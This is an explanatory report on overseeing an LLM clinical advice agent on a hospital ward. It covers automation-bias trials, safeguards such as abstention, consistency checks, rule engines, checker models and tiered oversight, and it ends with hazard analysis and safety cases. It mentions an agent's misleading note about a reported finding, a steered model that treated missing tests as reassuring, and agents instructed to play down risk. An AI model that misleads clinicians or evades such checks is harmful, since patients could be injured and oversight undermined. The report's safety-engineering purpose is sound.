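The 83% is probably higher than the rate would be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and each doctor had assessed the patient and chosen a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation. The doctors were under no time pressure and took about five minutes per case. Mistaking an oxygen shortage for a slipped clip is a subtler error, and the nurse may have only seconds to catch it. This simulation and the trauma experiment also tested mostly doctors, whereas the ward agent would usually advise a nurse first.

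### Trials of automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it did not flag, is much older than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

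*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

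The first trial to plant errors in a language model's advice to doctors trained in using AI took place in Pakistan in 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and the results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

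Doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors did not affect reasoning scores in the other three, the drop in the cases with errors was about 23 points before adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the advice, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger.

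The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. But the errors misled doctors even though they had over 12 minutes per case and had recently learnt to question AI output. Training alone is therefore unlikely to protect a nurse who has 30 seconds to check advice.

A later trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues meant to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice. All 72 doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a score averaged from three other language models' ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than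 the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising because a coloured light takes almost no time to read. However, the researchers inserted the errors into otherwise normal advice, and other models may detect such errors fairly easily. Those models might miss an error that all the models tend to make, such as treating an old blood pressure as current, and a green light on wrong advice could make a nurse less likely to check it. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

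Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently missed or rejected much of what it got right. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made treatment decisions as the facts of each case emerged in stages. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement with GPT-4 in that trial as modest.

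Evidence from real clinics is thinner and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But the researchers had not planted errors in the chatbot's output, and clinic doctors have their patient in front of them.

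### Why explanations often fail to help

Having the agent give its reasons, so that the nurse can see where it went wrong, has had disappointing results. In the sepsis simulation, each recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had influenced it most and the predicted effect on the risk of death. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked.

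The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, so they did notice something was odd. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few doctors. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. A hospital that only asks its staff whether they like the explanations could therefore get a misleading answer.

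Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors looked back at the patient, monitor or chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors seem to have compared the advice with the opinion they had already formed. This works for a doctor who has just examined the patient, but a nurse who has not yet seen the patient has no such opinion to compare the advice with.

Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which accuracy fell by about 21% when wrong answers came with explanations. Medical students deferred more to the wrong advice, but experienced physicians' accuracy held steady. The physicians' result seems to conflict with the trial in Pakistan, where errors misled qualified doctors. The tasks and the doctors' experience differed, and either could explain the conflict.

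An agent's explanation is most useful on the ward when it points the nurse to something to check, such as "not confirmed: nobody has checked the clip". If the agent instead writes "poor waveform suggests a displaced probe", the nurse learns how it reached its conclusion but not whether the probe clipped to the patient's finger has moved.

### Counting the errors that get through

Oversight can fail because staff follow wrong advice or because they refuse right advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If staff catch 60 of the wrong ones, they follow the other 40, and if haste cuts the number they catch to 30, they follow 70. If they also refuse 10% of the 900 right ones, 90 good recommendations are lost.

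| | With time to check | In haste |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 40 | 70 |
| Right advice refused | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 130 | 160 |

We calculated the totals by assuming that refusing right advice always leads to a wrong decision and that catching wrong advice always leads to a right one. We can't tell from them whether the agent helps unless we know how many wrong decisions the same staff would make without it. If they would make 150 in the same 1,000 situations, the agent prevents 20 when they have time to check and adds 10 when they don't. But hurried staff also make more wrong decisions without the agent. If they would make 200, the agent still prevents 40. A fair comparison therefore needs the same staffing and time pressure with and without the agent.

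The sum can be written as a formula. If *e* is the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that staff catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they refuse, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

With *f* at 10%, this is 0.1 + 0.3*e* when staff catch 60% of errors and 0.1 + 0.6*e* when they catch 30%. The result is better than a team that is wrong 15% of the time only if the agent's own error rate is below 17% in the first case and 8% in the second. Halving the share of errors that staff catch therefore halves the agent error rate the hospital can tolerate.

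Making staff more suspicious of advice can also lead them to refuse correct advice. With the rates from the sepsis simulation, staff would follow only 17 of the 100 wrong recommendations but refuse 261 of the 900 right ones. The number of refusals overstates the harm, because several doses may be reasonable for a patient with sepsis, and a doctor who refuses one safe dose may choose another. Emergency calls offer fewer safe alternatives, since refusing correct advice to call the team leaves the patient without help. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a 2026 article in JAMA raises the possibility that doctors' supervision sometimes makes an AI's decisions less accurate.

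The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Under the invented values used earlier, missing a real shortage of oxygen is 50 times as bad as making a needless call. A hospital would therefore want to know how many errors its nurses catch and which ones.

### Who may refuse

In most hospitals, a doctor can reject a recommended treatment and choose another. A nurse can usually hold back a treatment that seems unsafe and call the doctor, but can't prescribe a different drug. Many hospitals let any member of staff call the emergency team. So a nurse who disagrees with "recheck in 30 minutes" can call for help, but has to persuade someone else if the disputed advice is "give the clot-dissolving drug".

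Protocols can take away much of this freedom, as they nearly did in Nevada. An agent might put the chance of sepsis at only 50%, but the flag that triggers rapid fluids doesn't show that figure, so the bedside nurse receives an order with no sign of the uncertainty behind it. Refusing the order means defying a superior and a written rule, which Hart did but a new nurse might not.

Such a protocol still saves time, which matters because sepsis can kill quickly. The hospital could keep most of the speed by adding a short check, such as asking the nurse to look for signs of kidney failure before giving the full dose. It could also say in advance who decides when the nurse and the agent disagree, and have staff start any safe measures, such as oxygen, in the meantime.

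A right to refuse is of little use if staff can't exercise it in time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control. A "reject" button on the ward agent's screen provides oversight only to the extent that nurses press it when the advice is wrong, though its presence alone would look like oversight in an audit. To measure how often they do, somebody has to find out afterwards which advice was wrong.

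### One person and many patients

Hospitals can also move the checking away from the bedside. With simple alerts, one person can monitor many patients. One morning, a technician at Houston Methodist was watching 446 patients' wearable sensors. Checking an agent's advice takes longer than reading an alert, and when one person covers that many patients, even a small increase in work can cause long delays.

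Suppose, with invented numbers, that one nurse reviews the advice for 40 patients. The agent makes one recommendation per patient every four hours, which is ten an hour, and each check takes four minutes on average. The nurse is busy for 40 minutes of every hour and seems to have time to spare. But recommendations arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. If the length of the checks also varies at random, the average wait before a check begins is

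*s* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average time per check and *u* is the share of time the nurse is busy. Here *u* is two-thirds, so the average wait is eight minutes. With 52 patients there are 13 recommendations an hour, *u* rises to 87%, and the wait becomes 26 minutes. Adding 30% more patients has more than tripled the delay.

Eight minutes is too long a wait for a patient who may be short of oxygen. The agent could put the most urgent advice at the front of the queue, but it would rank the advice using the same inference the nurse is supposed to check. If it mistook a real oxygen shortage for a probe fault, the advice about that patient would go to the back.

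A remote reviewer also sees mostly what the agent sees. They can notice that the blood pressure reading is 40 minutes old, but they can't reseat the clip. Preston and colleagues warn that automation in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside, where they get the information that makes their checks independent. Remote review makes more sense as an addition to bedside nurses. The reviewer can handle questions about the record and phone the ward when somebody needs to look at the patient.

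### Whether oversight mainly moves the blame

Critics argue that a "human in the loop" protects the hospital and the software company more than it protects patients. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which American doctors can face blame both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. They also cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of agentic AI measured technical correctness but only 30% assessed human factors. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects and found that only one used a method to study the wider system of people and tasks around the technology. If these samples are typical, hospitals are relying on human oversight that developers have mostly not tested.

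The experiments partly support this criticism. Trained doctors with ample time followed advice with planted errors, so it would be unfair to hold a hurried nurse responsible for catching every error. Fear of blame may also make checks worse. Participants in the trauma study worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation, and a nurse with the same worry might follow advice that looks wrong because following it is easier to defend.

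Bedside staff have information the agent doesn't. Hart saw the catheter, and the ward nurse can see whether the patient's lips are blue and whether the clip is on the finger. Even a better language model would lack these facts unless somebody recorded them. Taking the nurse out of the decision would therefore remove the best source of information about the patient, whoever was held responsible.

Each argument is right about a different kind of oversight. Nurses add information that can change the decision when they go to the bed, have time to look and have the authority to refuse the advice. The criticism holds when a nurse approves advice on a phone while treating somebody else, which adds little beyond a record of who approved it. If each bedside check takes two minutes, checking 1,000 recommendations takes about 33 hours of nursing time. If a hospital installs the agent without providing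 those hours, its nurses will have to take the time from other patients or skip the checks.

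## Technical safeguards around the agent

Nurses in a hurry miss some of an agent's errors, so a hospital also needs software that catches errors before the advice reaches anyone. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) place such safeguards along the agent's loop, with filters on what it reads, checks on its plans, gates on its actions and a log of every step. For an agent that only advises, the last gate checks each message before it reaches the nurse.

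### Checks on the readings

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible and with other readings. A range check would reject an oxygen saturation of 810%, but it would accept 81% because patients' saturation can fall that low. Comparing two devices is more informative. The finger oximeter also measures pulse rate, which can be checked against the heart rate from the chest electrodes. If the oximeter shows 74 and the electrodes show 128, the oximeter is probably not following the patient's pulse, and its 81% deserves little trust. If both show 128, the 81% is more credible. An irregular heart rhythm can also make the two rates differ, because weak beats may not reach the finger.

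Software that checks patient readings should label doubtful ones and leave them in place. When a patient collapses, the new readings look implausible next to the earlier ones, so software that deleted sudden jumps would delete some of the evidence of emergencies.

An age check needs a limit for each kind of reading, which the earlier formula for stale data can give. If a hospital accepts a 20% chance that the patient's state has changed since the reading, then 1 − exp(−*rt*) = 0.2, so *t* = 0.22 ÷ *r*. The limit is 27 minutes if the state changes once every two hours on average, and just under seven minutes if it changes every 30 minutes. The ward patient's 40-minute-old blood pressure reading is older than both limits. The limit should also be shorter when another vital sign changes, as the heart rate has here.

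These checks can't detect every fault. If a nurse charts a blood pressure late without correcting the time, the reading will look current. Otherwise valid readings from another patient also pass, as do oximeter readings that are too high because the patient has dark skin.

### Showing gaps and conflicts

The agent and the nurse both need to see what the checks found. A language model may overlook a blood test that doesn't appear in its text, so the harness can mark the test as missing. For example, the sample record in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) has "Not measured" beside two blood tests. But the model still has to interpret the gap. In one sample answer, a model given an instruction meant to steer its reasoning wrote that missing oxygen and white-cell measurements might reflect stability, and counted this as a protective factor. By the same reasoning,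 an agent would treat the ward patient's missing blood tests as reassuring, when perhaps nobody had time to order them.

The nurse's display could read: "Saturation 81%, poor signal. Blood pressure 40 minutes old. No blood tests today. Nobody has checked the clip." If the agent had written "blood pressure stable", the nurse would see that the reading was old. The display would also show any conflicting readings side by side, so that the agent could not choose one without the nurse seeing the others. However, the trauma experiment found no clear benefit from displaying information alone, and software can list only the gaps it has been built to look for.

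### When the agent should abstain

If the data are too poor to support a recommendation, the agent can abstain and hand the decision to a person. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, defines abstention strictly. An agent that acts and then adds a warning has not abstained, and neither has one that silently guesses which patient the user meant. By this standard, "give the clot-dissolving drug, but note that the blood pressure reading is old" is still a recommendation.

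An agent should not abstain just because data are missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models correctly identify when incomplete data are enough for a judgement, using clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. A previous stroke adds two points to this score. If a hospital treats everyone who scores two or more, its doctors can decide to treat a patient who has had a stroke without knowing whether the patient also has heart failure.

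The ward agent can reason in the same way. With the invented figures, a new blood pressure reading would move the chance of a real oxygen shortage to either 29% or 79%. Both are far above the 2% threshold for calling the team, so the agent can advise the call without the new reading. It should withhold advice on the clot-dissolving drug, because that decision depends heavily on blood pressure. It therefore makes more sense for the agent to decide whether to abstain for each action separately than for the patient as a whole.

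The agent can also ask for the missing fact before it hands the case over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking and handing over as different choices, and warns that needless handovers could delay care or add to clinicians' work. In the ward case, the agent would first ask a nurse to reseat the probe.

Models often fail to abstain when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human reviewers judged when missing information made abstention the right response to a medical question. The reviewers agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that the two models whose marking came closest to the physicians' never abstained, so their errors came with no signal that a doctor should check them.

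### Comparing repeated runs

Another approach is to check whether the model gives the same answer twice, rather than rely on its stated confidence. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested this with an agent running on local computers. The agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and received the results from real past records. The test used 551 cases covering seven diseases, including pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.

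The agent worked through each case five times. Software then turned each final diagnosis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity of each of the ten pairs of diagnoses. The average was the consistency score, with 1 meaning full agreement. If four runs agree exactly and the fifth has a similarity of *s* to the others, six pairs score 1 and four score *s*, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4*s*. This falls below 0.90 when *s* is below 0.75, so a single run with a very different diagnosis is enough to send the case to a doctor.

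At this threshold, the agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and was right in 98.9% of them. The table shows the results per 1,000 cases, rounded.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 488 | 5 | 494 |
| Passed to staff | 417 | 89 | 506 |

By abstaining on 506 cases, the agent avoided most of its errors, but it also passed staff 417 cases that it had right. Abstention reduces total errors only if staff are wrong on fewer than 18% of the 506 cases, which is the agent's own error rate on them. If staff were wrong on 10%, there would be about 56 errors in total, compared with 94 if everyone followed the agent throughout. If haste raised their error rate to 25%, the total would be about 132.

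Consistency was a better indicator of whether a diagnosis was right than the probability the model assigned to its own words. Given one right and one wrong diagnosis at random, the right one had the higher consistency score about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's probability. When the researchers withheld the history from the simulated patient, it made up its symptoms, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, but the model's probability hardly changed, and for pneumonia it rose as accuracy fell. An agent on a ward with partial data could fail in the same way, expressing more confidence when it has less information.

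The 98.9% may not carry over to emergencies, though. All the cases came from one Boston hospital's records, and every patient had one of the seven diseases, so the agent never had to recognise a slipped clip. On 990 published case reports from ten groups of specialties, the best result was 89.9% accuracy with only 32.0% of cases kept. In some of the remaining errors, the agent gave the same familiar diagnosis in every run. Accuracy was also lower in older patients. Changing the software that compares the diagnoses changed how many cases the agent kept, so the threshold depends on the setup.

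Repeated runs also take more time or computing power. Ten runs per case cut the errors among kept cases from three to one, but even five runs used about five times as much computing as one. If a single run takes 90 seconds, as in the comparison of emergency diagnosis described earlier, five runs in sequence take seven and a half minutes. Running them at the same time avoids most of this wait, but the handover may still reach a nurse who is busy. It should therefore include a safe first step. For example, "Go to bed 12 now and reseat the probe, because the 81% reading may be wrong" is more useful than "unable to advise".

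### Rules that block named dangers

A fixed rule can block dangerous advice regardless of the model's reasons for giving it. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for such rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In a rule about allergies, the trigger would be any proposal to give a drug. The check would look for a recorded allergy to that drug or a closely related one, and the enforcement would stop the message and return the reason to the agent. Other rules can require a person's confirmation or make the model re-examine its plan.

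In tests, these rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action by agents in simulated robot tasks. They added only milliseconds of delay, which is a great advantage over repeated runs in an emergency. Wang and colleagues did not test them in hospitals, where the facts a rule needs are often missing. If a patient's daughter told a nurse about a penicillin allergy and nobody recorded it, a rule that checks for recorded allergies would still allow penicillin.

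Rules also depend on somebody foreseeing each danger. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Clinicians would need to write or at least review the rules for a ward. In one precedent, the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project used experts' knowledge to define safety rules for software that advises on sepsis. Imperial College London's *translational ai in critical care* describes a further step, adjusting what such software is rewarded for in training so that it performs better within set safety limits. A hospital that buys a ready-made language model usually can't retrain it, so the hospital's rules have to be applied outside the model.

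Rules can also prevent errors of omission. Suppose a rule blocks any advice to wait when a patient's oxygen saturation is below 88% and nobody has looked at the patient since the alarm. It would block "probable probe fault, recheck in 30 minutes" whether or not the clip had slipped. In the earlier example of 112 alarms, the rule would send a nurse to all 48 patients who were short of oxygen and to 64 who were not. If each check takes a minute, the 64 unnecessary ones would take about an hour in total. But a patient with chronic lung disease whose saturation is usually 87% would trigger the rule all day, so doctors would need to set a lower limit for that patient.

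### A second model as checker

A second language model can look for errors that no fixed rule covers. Saint Luke's in Kansas City already uses one to check summaries of records. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues measured how much such a checker adds to fixed rules (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). Six agents did simulated office work in a radiology department, such as recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about an urgent finding. The study used 48 invented cases, plus a second version of 43 of them in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body.

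Each agent worked through all 91 versions three times, once with only ordinary access permissions, once with 11 fixed rules added, and once with the rules and a model as checker. The rules tested, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right patient and examination. The checker read the sources and assessed whether they supported the agent's proposed entry. If either safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise it twice. The researchers counted a block as justified if the entry would have been wrong.

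| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Justified blocks | Unjustified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | none | none |
| With rules | 16.7% | 71 | 125 |
| With rules and checker | 13.2% | 191 | 404 |

One justified block concerned a pulmonary embolism that nobody had reported to the referring doctor. The agent had added a note saying that a different finding, from the previous day's X-ray, had been communicated. A reader could have thought this meant the doctor knew about the embolism. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the note and asked for someone to tell the doctor.

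The rules and the checker together cut serious errors by about a third (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5 percentage points). Adding the checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The rules alone cut errors by 2.8 points, but the true effect could be zero. Eminovic and colleagues never tried the checker without the rules, so the study can't show which works better alone. The 595 blocks in the last row include blocks by both the rules and the checker.

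About two-thirds of the blocks were unjustified. These did not reduce the share of tasks the agents completed correctly, because the agents could try again, but in an emergency each new attempt delays the advice. With both safeguards, the average time per task ranged from 30 seconds for the fastest agent to eight minutes for the slowest, not counting the checker's time. In 41 of the 170 attempts with a justified block, a serious error remained, for example because the agent removed only the sentence that triggered the block.

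The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, serious errors ranged from 7.3% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Using a larger model as the checker did not reduce errors in the two agents tested with it. The agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make a serious error. They had mostly seen the information and misjudged it, and a checker reading the same document could misjudge it too. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from a checker. Their agent's diagnostic accuracy was 87.1% when it could consult a second medical model first, compared with 88.4% when it could not.

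### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Hospitals pass difficult cases from nurse to doctor to specialist. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) copies this hierarchy with language models. One model chooses which medical roles a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent then gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a vote on whether to escalate. One vote is enough to propose sending the case up, but the higher tier can refuse it. A final model reads all the opinions and decides.

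The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety tests. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke medical errors, against 60.6% for the next best method, in which models debate. On a test of "medical triage" it scored 62.0% against 57.1%, and in a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. But the triage test covers the ethics of allocating scarce resources, such as whom to treat first under a given principle, not whether a model can recognise a patient in danger. The description of another test defines a lower score as safer, but the results treat a higher score as better. None of the five tests used live readings from a ward.

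Two of the findings could still help in designing a ward system. Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere, plausibly because a case that the lowest tier wrongly classifies as safe may never reach the others. The system also requested human help in many cases where its agents were over 90% confident, mostly because they rated the risk high or critical. A ward agent could likewise request a bedside check whenever a mistake might be fatal, regardless of its confidence score. Kim and colleagues also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents grew, though less than in two rival systems.

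### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement between two models is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Choosing a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that both types made grading errors in the same places.

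Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. Among ten models that judged other models' answers, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. For ten judges this is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. However many judges a hospital added, the result could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

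Two models that read the same faulty sensor can also make the same mistake, even if they reason completely independently. Suppose the ward agent and its checker receive the same readings, which, correctly interpreted, indicate a 43% chance of a real oxygen shortage. The checker's opinion can depend only on the data it received, so given those readings, it is equally likely to conclude that the shortage is real whether the patient is short of oxygen or the sensor clip has slipped. Its opinion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, and the chance stays at 43%. If the clip has slipped, both models may wrongly agree that the patient needs oxygen.

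A checker can still correct bad reasoning. If the agent had overlooked the age of the blood pressure reading and arrived at 29%, a good checker could detect the mistake. But neither model can get new information about the patient from the same readings. Reseating the probe and measuring again would provide new information and, as calculated earlier, move the chance to 97% or 7%.

The new measurement's errors must also be independent of the first measurement's errors. Suppose the first reading might be false because of cold hands, and a nurse puts a second probe on the other hand. If that probe also read low in 30% of false alarms and 90% of real shortages, a second low reading would raise the chance of a real shortage only to 69%. A blood sample from an artery would be stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on circulation in the fingers, but it takes longer. This argument comes from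 probability theory, not from a trial. By this reasoning, a second probe is a better purchase for a hospital than a second model when the main doubt is about the sensor.

### When the agent or the network fails

Any of this software can stop working. In the radiology study, if the checker failed, the system blocked the agent from writing anything. This is reasonable for a record, because somebody can write the note later, but blocking a call to the emergency team could be fatal. If the checker is down, a ward system could hold back advice to give a clot-dissolving drug but let through advice to call for help.

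If the agent fails, the ward has to return to its ordinary protocol, with nurses taking vital signs on schedule and calling the team when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The bedside monitor's own alarms should never depend on the agent or the hospital network. If the agent has not produced advice within a set time, say 20 seconds, the nurse should receive the plain alarm, such as "bed 12, saturation 81%, poor signal".

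Staff must also be able to tell when the agent has failed. A crashed agent sends no messages, so staff could mistake it for one that has found nothing wrong. The screen could show when the agent last completed a check and display a warning if that was more than a minute ago. A partial failure is harder to notice, for example when the network stops delivering new readings and the agent keeps using the old ones. Checking the age of the readings would catch this, provided the check used the time they were measured.

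The ordinary protocol may also have become weaker since the hospital adopted the agent. At Houston Methodist, for example, nurses can take routine vital signs only every eight hours because they rely on wearable sensors. If such a system failed and nobody noticed, a patient could deteriorate for almost eight hours before the next check.

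## Hazard analysis and the safety case

A ward that checks patients less often because it relies on sensors has created a hazard, even if all its software works. Hospitals can look for such hazards before they deploy an agent. Analysts ask how each of the agent's outputs could harm a patient and turn the answers into requirements for the software and the staff. The hospital then has to argue from evidence that the ward meets those requirements.

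### Four questions about one recommendation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed. Analysts first name the harm they want to prevent, then draw the system as a loop. On the ward, the agent sends advice to the nurse, the nurse treats the patient, and the sensors send new readings to the agent. For each instruction in the loop, the analysts ask whether it could do harm if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or continues too long.

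The table applies these questions to "call the emergency team". The time limit in it is invented.

| When the advice is unsafe | A cause in the ward case | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need it and don't get it | The agent blames the 81% on the clip and advises a recheck in 30 minutes | The agent must not advise waiting until somebody has looked at the patient |
| Staff get it when it does harm | The team is treating a cardiac arrest, and the agent has no data on where the team is | The agent must check whether the team is free and, if not, name another doctor to call |
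| It comes too early or too late | The agent spends 90 seconds looking for blood tests before it sends anything | A first message must reach a nurse within 20 seconds of the alarm |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The reseated probe shows 93% for a few seconds, and the agent withdraws its advice | Only a clinician at the bedside may cancel the advice |

None of these causes involves a broken part. An agent that searches for blood tests is doing what its developers intended, and the search is dangerous only because a patient is waiting.

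Each question can have several answers. The call may come too early if nobody has touched the clip. It may also do harm if the patient has changed beds and the team runs to the wrong one. Engineers usually ask the last question about continuous actions, such as running a pump. For the ward agent, it is about how long the advice stays on the nurse's screen. If the agent keeps repeating the message after the team has arrived, somebody has to interrupt the patient's care to silence a phone.

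The analysts also have to ask the same questions about the nurse, who gives instructions too. If the nurse receives the right advice but doesn't call the team, the patient is in the same danger as if the agent had never sent it.

A requirement that removes one hazard can add another. Suppose the first message to the nurse is to reseat the probe and call the team only if the reading stays low. In the earlier invented figures, 48 of 112 alarms come from a real shortage of oxygen. The reading would stay low in 90% of those 48 cases and in 2% of the other 64. The check would cut needless calls from 64 to about one, but it would delay the call for 43 patients who need the team, and about five others would show a normal reading despite a real shortage. To protect those five, the analysts would need a further requirement, for example that the nurse watches the patient's breathing and takes a blood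 pressure before leaving the bed.

### Building the case

The analysts enter each hazard in a hazard log, with its causes, its severity and the requirements meant to control it. The log is the starting point for the safety case, in which the hospital argues that it has controlled these hazards well enough.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing did the same after their own disasters. Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the organisation that runs the system argues how it meets the goal. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that connects them, the context and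 the evidence.

The hospital begins with the top claim. For the ward agent, it might be:

"On Ward 5, the agent gives registered nurses acceptably safe advice about adult medical patients whose oxygen alarm has sounded. The agent may advise them only to check the patient, take a measurement, call the ward doctor or call the emergency team."

This wording limits the claim to a particular ward and to specified users, patients and advice, so the hospital makes no claim about children or surgical patients. It excludes advice on clot-dissolving drugs because, in the earlier example, an agent that accepted the low oxygen reading as true would have wrongly recommended one. "Acceptably safe" also needs a definition that can be checked. To use invented figures, the hospital might define it to mean that no more than one in 100 patients with a real shortage of oxygen waits over five minutes for help,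 and that patients wait no longer than they did with the old alarms.

The hospital then divides the top claim into smaller ones. For each, it writes down what evidence would support the claim and what finding would defeat it.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each reading reaches the agent with the right patient, the time of measurement and any signal warning | Comparison of the agent's data with checks at the bedside, including after bed moves | A monitor sends one patient's readings under another's name |
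| Inference | The agent's stated chance of a real shortage matches what nurses find | Recorded alarms with poor waveforms and missing tests, each with a bedside finding | The agent misses many more shortages in patients with dark skin |
| Advice | The agent stays within the four permitted kinds of advice and meets the requirements from the hazard analysis | Repeated runs on recorded alarms, with clinicians reviewing the messages | The same data produce safe advice in one run and dangerous advice in the next |
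| Clinician oversight | A nurse reaches the bed within a minute and can call the team whatever the agent advises | Timed responses on day and night shifts | Nurses approve the advice on their phones without going to the bed |
| Safeguards | Staff receive the plain alarm within 20 seconds if the agent or network fails | Deliberate shutdowns on the ward | The screen looks normal after new readings have stopped arriving |
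| Monitoring | The hospital learns of harmful advice within a week and can switch the agent off | Incident reports matched to the alarm log, and a rehearsed switch-off | Nobody records what the nurse found after each alarm |

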